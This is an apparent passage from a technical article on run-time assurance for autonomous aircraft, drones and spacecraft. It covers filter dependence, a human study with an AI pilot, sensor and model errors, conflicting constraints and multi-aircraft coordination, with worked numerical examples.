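*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) argues that an agent's dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter stays on in use. Training with the filter should also improve the performance of an agent that will always fly with one. *FAITH* (2026) reports that agents earned less reward when their training didn't account for the filter, because they hadn't adapted to it.

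But a fault or an interlock can block RTA, and an agent that depends on it is then more dangerous than one that learned to be safe by itself. Dependence also weakens the statistical case for RTA, which relies on rescues being rare. An agent that relies on RTA in every approach would need rescuing far more often than the once in 10,000 hours allowed in the earlier illustration.

Developers should therefore count interventions and test the agent with RTA off, at least in simulation. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents learn both what to command and how long to wait before the next command. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, RTA intervened on 80.6 per cent of the steps in a pendulum task. The conventional backup controller thus produced most of the pendulum's behaviour, but reporting only safety would have given the agent the credit.

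The RTA override and its penalty also had a benefit in the same experiments, since agents without them needed to send commands 1.3 to 1.8 times as often in simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a quadrotor. The comparison removed the override and the penalty together, so it can't show which of them helped.

Agents trained entirely in simulation may not need RTA during training. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained without RTA, but with a penalty for safety violations, were consistently among the best when they later operated without it. When training itself has to be safe, they recommend RTA with a penalty for interventions. Of the four types of RTA, explicit switching worked best for learning. They attribute this to the fact that it intervenes later than a filter does, leaving the agent freer to explore.

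### Twenty-seven people and an AI pilot

In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024) put 27 people in a flight simulator as intelligence analysts aboard an aircraft flown by an AI pilot. Only five had any flight experience. The participants had to identify all the ships in an area as quickly as possible while keeping away from armed enemy ships, which could damage the aircraft.

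Each participant worked with four versions of the AI pilot, at a low workload of 10 ships and a high one of 20:

| Version | How the AI pilot and the participant shared control |
|---|---|
| Waypoint | The AI flew a search pattern and accepted every waypoint the participant entered |
| Collaborative | The AI could refuse a waypoint |
| Collision avoidance, with RTA | The AI suggested ways round the armed ships, avoided them if the participant did nothing, and blended the participant's waypoints with its own avoidance |
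| Search optimisation | The AI suggested better search patterns on request, and the participant accepted or vetoed them |

The RTA version used control barrier functions to keep the aircraft out of range of the ships' weapons. The researchers measured damage to the aircraft and the length of the mission. They also measured the participants' workload, trust, situational awareness and opinion of how well the mission went.

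RTA reduced damage to the aircraft but made missions longer, as expected when an aircraft flies around danger instead of over it. Participants rated the RTA version higher for acceptance, but they were frustrated when the AI changed their route without explaining why. Under the high workload, they were most aware of the situation with the search optimisation version, which required them to review each suggestion before the AI acted on it.

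These results may not carry over to professional pilots. An F-16 pilot who has a flight path in mind may object to a change that a newcomer would accept. The RTA version also differed from the others by suggesting safer routes as well as enforcing them, so participants may have valued the suggestions more than the override. Testing a fifth version that made the same suggestions but could not change the route would separate the two effects.

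## When does the protection fail?

An RTA system's guarantee holds only if the monitor has accurate data, the vehicle responds as its model predicts, a safe escape exists, and no other system or aircraft interferes. Any of these conditions can fail in flight. Most remedies add robustness by making the system intervene earlier, which leaves the primary controller less room to operate.

### Wrong data

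A monitor acts on an estimate of the vehicle's state, so the protection can fail when that estimate is wrong. For example, if a follower must stay 30 metres from its leader, closes at 20 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², its backup controller has to start braking at 130 metres, ignoring delay. If a neural network estimates the gap from camera images and its estimates are 10 per cent too long in haze, the true gap is only 118 metres when the estimate reaches 130. The follower then stops closing 18 metres from the leader.

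The error is more dangerous if the primary controller uses the same estimate. In the haze, a controller that normally starts to slow down at 140 metres starts at 127. It then needs a rescue because it slowed down late, and the haze delays the rescue too.

Shared failures of this kind undermine the statistical case for RTA. In the earlier illustration, the aircraft needed one rescue in 10,000 hours and had one accident in a billion hours. If just 1 per cent of the rescues are needed because of a fault that also keeps the monitor from detecting the danger in time, the rate rises to one accident in a million hours. A better backup controller would not help, since the backup starts too late in those cases.

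A monitor that shares sensors with the system it checks can be misled by the same fault, so the obvious remedy is to give it its own. Cofer describes a taxiing aircraft that checks its camera-based neural network against satellite navigation. Running a different program on the same camera would be cheaper and would protect against a badly trained network, but not against dirt on the lens. The problem isn't limited to neural networks. If an F-16's mission computer supplies both the pilot's altitude display and Auto GCAS, a fault in that computer could mislead both.

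With two independent distance sensors, the monitor can use the shorter reading. The follower is then unprotected only if both readings are too long. However, nuisance activations become more frequent, because either sensor can now cause one by reading short. Three sensors and a rule that picks the middle reading can tolerate one sensor reading too long or too short, but they add weight and need more power and maintenance.

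Software checks are cheaper, and Hobbs and colleagues describe two. One watches for a missing "heartbeat", a signal that each component sends regularly to show that it is running. The other tests whether incoming values are reasonable. A sensor whose reading is stuck at 140 metres can pass both. To catch it, the system has to compare the readings with something else, as the input manager in ASTM F3269 does when it checks the gap against the closing speed.

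Such comparisons take time. Suppose a data link supplies the correct closing speed, and noise can shift each distance reading by up to a metre in either direction. In one 0.1-second cycle, the gap should shrink by 2 metres. The camera's 10 per cent error changes that by only 0.2 metres, which is too small to distinguish from noise. The discrepancy exceeds the largest possible noise only after more than a second. A constant error of 12 metres would never be detected this way, because it doesn't affect how fast the measured gap shrinks.

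Designers can also allow for errors that no check will catch. If the gap may be wrong by 2 metres and the closing speed by 1 m/s, the threshold becomes

$$30 + 2 + \frac{21^2}{2 \times 2} = 142 \text{ metres.}$$

The speed error accounts for 10 of the 12 extra metres. Adding a margin like this works for a radar with a known maximum error. Choosing one is much harder for a learned sensor. Testers might find that 99 per cent of its estimates were within 5 metres of the true value, but that result holds only for images like those in the test. A margin based on it offers no guarantee in weather that the test left out.

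### A vehicle that doesn't match its model

The follower's 130-metre threshold also depends on its brakes. If wear or a tailwind reduces the effective braking to 1.5 m/s², the follower needs $20^2/(2 \times 1.5) = 133$ metres to stop closing, and the threshold should be 163 metres. If the monitor still used 130 metres, the follower would brake too late and hit the leader.

| Actual braking (m/s²) | Threshold needed (m) | Result of starting at 130 m |
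|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 130 | Stops closing at 30 m |
| 1.5 | 163 | Hits the leader at 3.2 m/s |
| 1.0 | 230 | Hits the leader at 11.8 m/s |
| 0.5 | 430 | Hits the leader at 16.4 m/s |

Engineers could make the model more detailed, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that this can be exhausting and that the more complex model sometimes predicts less accurately than the simple one. Engineers could instead keep the simple model and add a disturbance $w$ with known limits. A safe set is *robustly forward invariant* if the vehicle stays inside it whatever values $w$ takes within those limits.

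For the follower, let $w$ be an unwanted acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case it cancels a quarter of the braking, so the robust margin uses 1.5 instead of 2:

$$h = d - 30 - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.5}.$$

A filter then has to satisfy the barrier condition $\dot{h} \geq -\alpha h$ for every possible $w$. Solving it for the commanded acceleration gives

$$u \leq 1.5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right) - w.$$

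The limit on $u$ changes in proportion to $w$, so the filter only has to check the two extreme values of $w$. The stricter is $w = 0.5$. At the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$, it requires $u \leq -2$, and $u = -2$ is the hardest braking available. A permitted command therefore always exists, provided that the disturbance stays within its limits.

The guarantee requires an extra 33 metres of room at 20 m/s and 75 metres at 30 m/s, on every flight. On a calm day with new brakes, a follower that starts braking at 163 metres stops closing at 63 metres, so the takeover comes earlier than necessary. Widening the limit for $w$ causes more of these nuisance activations, but a strong gust can exceed a narrow limit and void the guarantee.

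For an implicit monitor, which simulates the escape, a disturbance means that one simulated path is no longer enough. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, solve this for a spacecraft that must keep its line of sight within a set angle of a chosen direction. In each cycle, their filter works as follows:

1. It takes the current direction and rotation rates, and computes a box containing every state that the desired command could lead to under any permitted disturbance.
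2. From that box, it computes a series of further boxes for the backup controller's manoeuvre.
3. It accepts the desired command only if every box in the series respects the angle limit and the last one lies entirely within a backup set that engineers have already proved safe. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

The boxes grow with time. If the follower brakes for 5 seconds at somewhere between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², its position becomes uncertain by 12.5 metres and its speed by 5 m/s. To compute the boxes quickly, Abate and colleagues use mixed monotonicity, a property that lets one simulation with twice as many variables track two opposite corners of the box. The box may be larger than the true range of outcomes, so the filter may reject some safe commands. The same method can allow for bounded sensor errors, because the calculation can start from a box instead of a single state.

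Abate and colleagues tested the filter on a spacecraft simulator at Georgia Tech, where a person with a joystick supplied potentially unsafe commands. Each filter calculation took about 1 millisecond, and the platform updated its commands about every 100 milliseconds. Robustness therefore required little computing time in this case, although the model had only five state variables.

Building the backup set involved a harder compromise, between the size of the safe set and its robustness. A backup controller that reacts gently stays within the torque limits even when the spacecraft points far from the chosen direction, so it can work over a large region. A controller has to react strongly to resist disturbances, but it then reaches its torque limits sooner and works over a smaller region.

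*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* uses a simplified model of the X-62 that treats the aircraft as a point with no angle of attack, holds its airspeed constant during the simulated escape and neglects wind. Suppose an aircraft flies straight at a geofence at 250 m/s and escapes in a turn with a 60-degree bank. Without wind, it needs about 3.7 kilometres before it stops approaching the fence. A steady wind of 20 m/s towards the fence would carry it roughly 470 metres further. A buffer of that size would restore the protection, but would take a strip of usable airspace along every boundary. Measuring the wind would limit the buffer to the downwind side, but the protection would then also depend on the accuracy of the wind sensor.

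### When no safe manoeuvre is left

RTA keeps a vehicle in its safe set but can't rescue one that is already outside it. If the follower's sensor first detects an aircraft ahead at 100 metres, at a closing speed of 20 m/s, the follower has 30 metres too few and no controller can keep the limit. The only remedy is to avoid getting into that position. With a sensor range of 100 metres, the closing speed must never exceed

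$$\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times (100 - 30)} = 16.7 \text{ m/s,}$$

so the aircraft flies more slowly even when there is nothing ahead.

What counts as a refuge depends on the vehicle. The Guardrails developers had earlier tested their method on a quadrotor, which stopped from over 100 kilometres an hour before a virtual fence and could then hover. A jet can't stop, and the 180-degree turn in the example above needs 3.7 kilometres ahead and 7.4 kilometres to one side. Near the corner of a closed airspace, a turn away from one boundary can cross another. If the system checks the simulated turn against both boundaries, it can intervene before the jet reaches the corner, but in a small enough airspace the jet would have no safe states.

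An escape can also create a hazard for another aircraft. Suppose a third aircraft flies 60 metres behind the follower at the same speed and brakes just as hard, but starts 2 seconds later. The distance between them shrinks by $20 \times 2 = 40$ metres, which leaves 20. The follower has stayed clear of the leader, but its escape has broken the 30-metre limit behind it. The third aircraft could prevent this by staying at least 70 metres back, so the follower's safety case needs a requirement on an aircraft that the follower doesn't control.

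Designers should also decide what the system does once a violation is certain. Hobbs and colleagues note that steering back towards the safe set may not be the best response, and cite research on minimising damage when a collision is inevitable. At 31 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s, for example, the follower hits its leader even under full braking, whereas a sideways manoeuvre might miss the leader by 10 metres. Both outcomes break the 30-metre limit, so a backup controller designed only around that limit has no basis for selecting the miss over the collision.

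The tutorial advises against RTA where a simple or exhaustively verifiable controller would do. It also describes RTA as a possibly needless complication if the system isn't critical to safety or to the mission. RTA may be appropriate when the system is critical, only a complex controller can perform the task, and that controller can't be certified through simulation, tests and analysis.

The protection can fail when the vehicle cannot reach a state in which it can remain safely. A drone over an empty field can land almost anywhere, but a drone over a crowd may have no acceptable place to land if its battery runs low. Adding a monitor doesn't create a landing site, so the drone's operators would have to plan routes that keep one within reach.

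### Limits that conflict

The protection can fail when each limit has a safe response but no single response satisfies all of them. For example, if the limit in front requires the follower to brake at 1 m/s² or more and the limit behind allows at most 0.5 m/s², a filter that must respect both has no solution.

Designers can settle such conflicts in advance with a *slack variable*, which lets the filter break a less important limit at a very large penalty. If the slack applies to the limit behind, the filter brakes at 1 m/s², which keeps the limit in front and breaks the one behind by as little as possible. At least one limit must have no slack.

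McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues (*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, 2024) tested run-time assurance on a simulated 6U CubeSat. The satellite had to keep its sensor away from the Sun, its antenna towards the Earth, its battery charged and one side cool, without turning too fast or overspeeding its reaction wheels. The antenna limit caused the most conflicts in early trials. Because a satellite needs radio contact only at certain times, the researchers added slack to that limit, which let the satellite break it when it conflicted with the others.

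Of 5,000 simulations, each running for 2,000 seconds from a random starting state, 98.32 per cent succeeded. The other 84 runs broke at least one limit, and 49 of them broke two or more. The sensor pointed too close to the Sun in 43 runs. These counts leave out the antenna limit, which the analysis never treated as violated.

Some runs violated a limit even though every run began in a state that satisfied all the limits and their barrier conditions, with exact measurements, no disturbances and no primary controller pushing towards danger. A state can therefore be safe with respect to each limit separately and still lead to a violation, because avoiding one violation uses up the room needed to avoid another. To guarantee safety, engineers would have to find a safe set for all the limits together, which is much harder.

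When the filter found no solution in the simulations, it passed on the primary controller's command unchanged. This made little difference in the 5,000 runs, which had no primary commands, but in operation this default would remove the protection when it is most needed. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases.

McQuinn and colleagues also moved the slack to the Sun limit in one run to show that designers can choose which limit to relax. They report in the text that the satellite then broke the Sun limit and kept the antenna limit, but the caption to the plots lists the antenna and battery limits as broken too. Either way, slack only sets the order of priority when the satellite can't meet every limit, and doesn't ensure that the remaining limits hold.

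In the flight results published in 2026, Guardrails handles several limits with one backup manoeuvre, so two recoveries can't contradict each other. It simulates that manoeuvre and acts on the smallest margin along it. However, the same manoeuvre has to suit every danger. A level turn works for a geofence and an altitude floor, but a jet diving at a mountain needs to pull up.

### Safety systems that conflict

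Engineers often develop separate systems to protect against different dangers. An aircraft might have one system that avoids the ground and another that enforces a geofence, and both can command a manoeuvre at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues compare two ways to combine such systems.

In a modular design, each danger has its own monitor and backup controller, and a decision module chooses between them. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) imitates a human pilot by dealing with dangers one at a time, starting with the most critical. Engineers can verify each module separately and add new ones quickly. However, the aircraft may cross the geofence while it avoids the ground.

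An integrated design such as Auto ICAS first discards the manoeuvres that would fly the aircraft into the ground, then picks one of the rest that avoids other aircraft. It can find a better escape than a ground or air collision avoidance system would alone, but Hobbs and colleagues report a large increase in cost and development time.

The modular design, which deals with one danger at a time, is reasonable when one violation matters far less than the other. A few seconds outside a test range are better than a crash, provided that the airspace beyond is empty. The design is less suitable when both dangers can destroy the aircraft. If a jet climbs to avoid a ridge and heads towards another aircraft, it may be too late for either aircraft to turn away by the time the jet has cleared the ridge. The design lacks what Hobbs and colleagues call *viability*, which requires every action to leave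 a safe action available later. A decision module can check viability only if it simulates both dangers together, and the design is then no longer fully modular.

### Two aircraft that each expect the other to hold course

Avoiding another aircraft requires an assumption about what its pilot or controller will do. The tutorial simulates a small cooperative case in which two vehicles on a line try to drive towards each other. One filter adjusts both commands, and its backup manoeuvre applies full thrust to both vehicles in opposite directions. The filter looks 10 seconds ahead and omits the check on the final state, so the simulation demonstrates protection only for a limited time.

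Two drones need much less room to avoid each other if both react. Suppose they fly towards each other at 10 m/s each, can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s², and must stay 30 metres apart. If both brake, each needs 25 metres to stop, so they can wait until they are 80 metres apart. If only one reacts, it has to brake and then fly backwards until it matches the other's speed. Removing the 20 m/s closing speed takes 100 metres, so it must start when they are 130 metres apart. If it waits until 80 metres and the other drone doesn't react, they collide at a closing speed of about 9 m/s.

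When two drones can only move along a line, the more cautious assumption is that the other will hold course. If both assume this and start braking at 130 metres, they stop 80 metres apart. The same assumption is dangerous when the drones can go over or round each other. Suppose two identical drones meet head-on at the same height, and each monitor simulates a 40-metre climb past an aircraft that stays level. Both simulations show a safe escape, so both drones climb and meet 40 metres higher. Each system has worked as specified, so verifying them separately would not reveal the problem.

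A common rule, such as always turning right, coordinates the manoeuvres of aircraft that follow it. Auto ACAS instead coordinates them over a data link, so its protection depends on a working link and on both aircraft having the system.

Coordination is easier where one organisation controls all the vehicles. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own programs on small wheeled robots in an arena of about 3.7 by 4.3 metres. A motion-capture system tracks the robots, and control barrier functions adjust the users' commands to prevent collisions. Aircraft from different operators have no shared system that adjusts their commands in this way.

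The guarantee holds only if the other aircraft's operator keeps to the limit the designers assumed. The designers have to assume some limit on that aircraft's behaviour because they can't prepare for everything it might do. For example, if an oncoming drone accelerates at 2 m/s² towards one that can only back away at 2 m/s², the closing speed never falls, and no takeover threshold is large enough.
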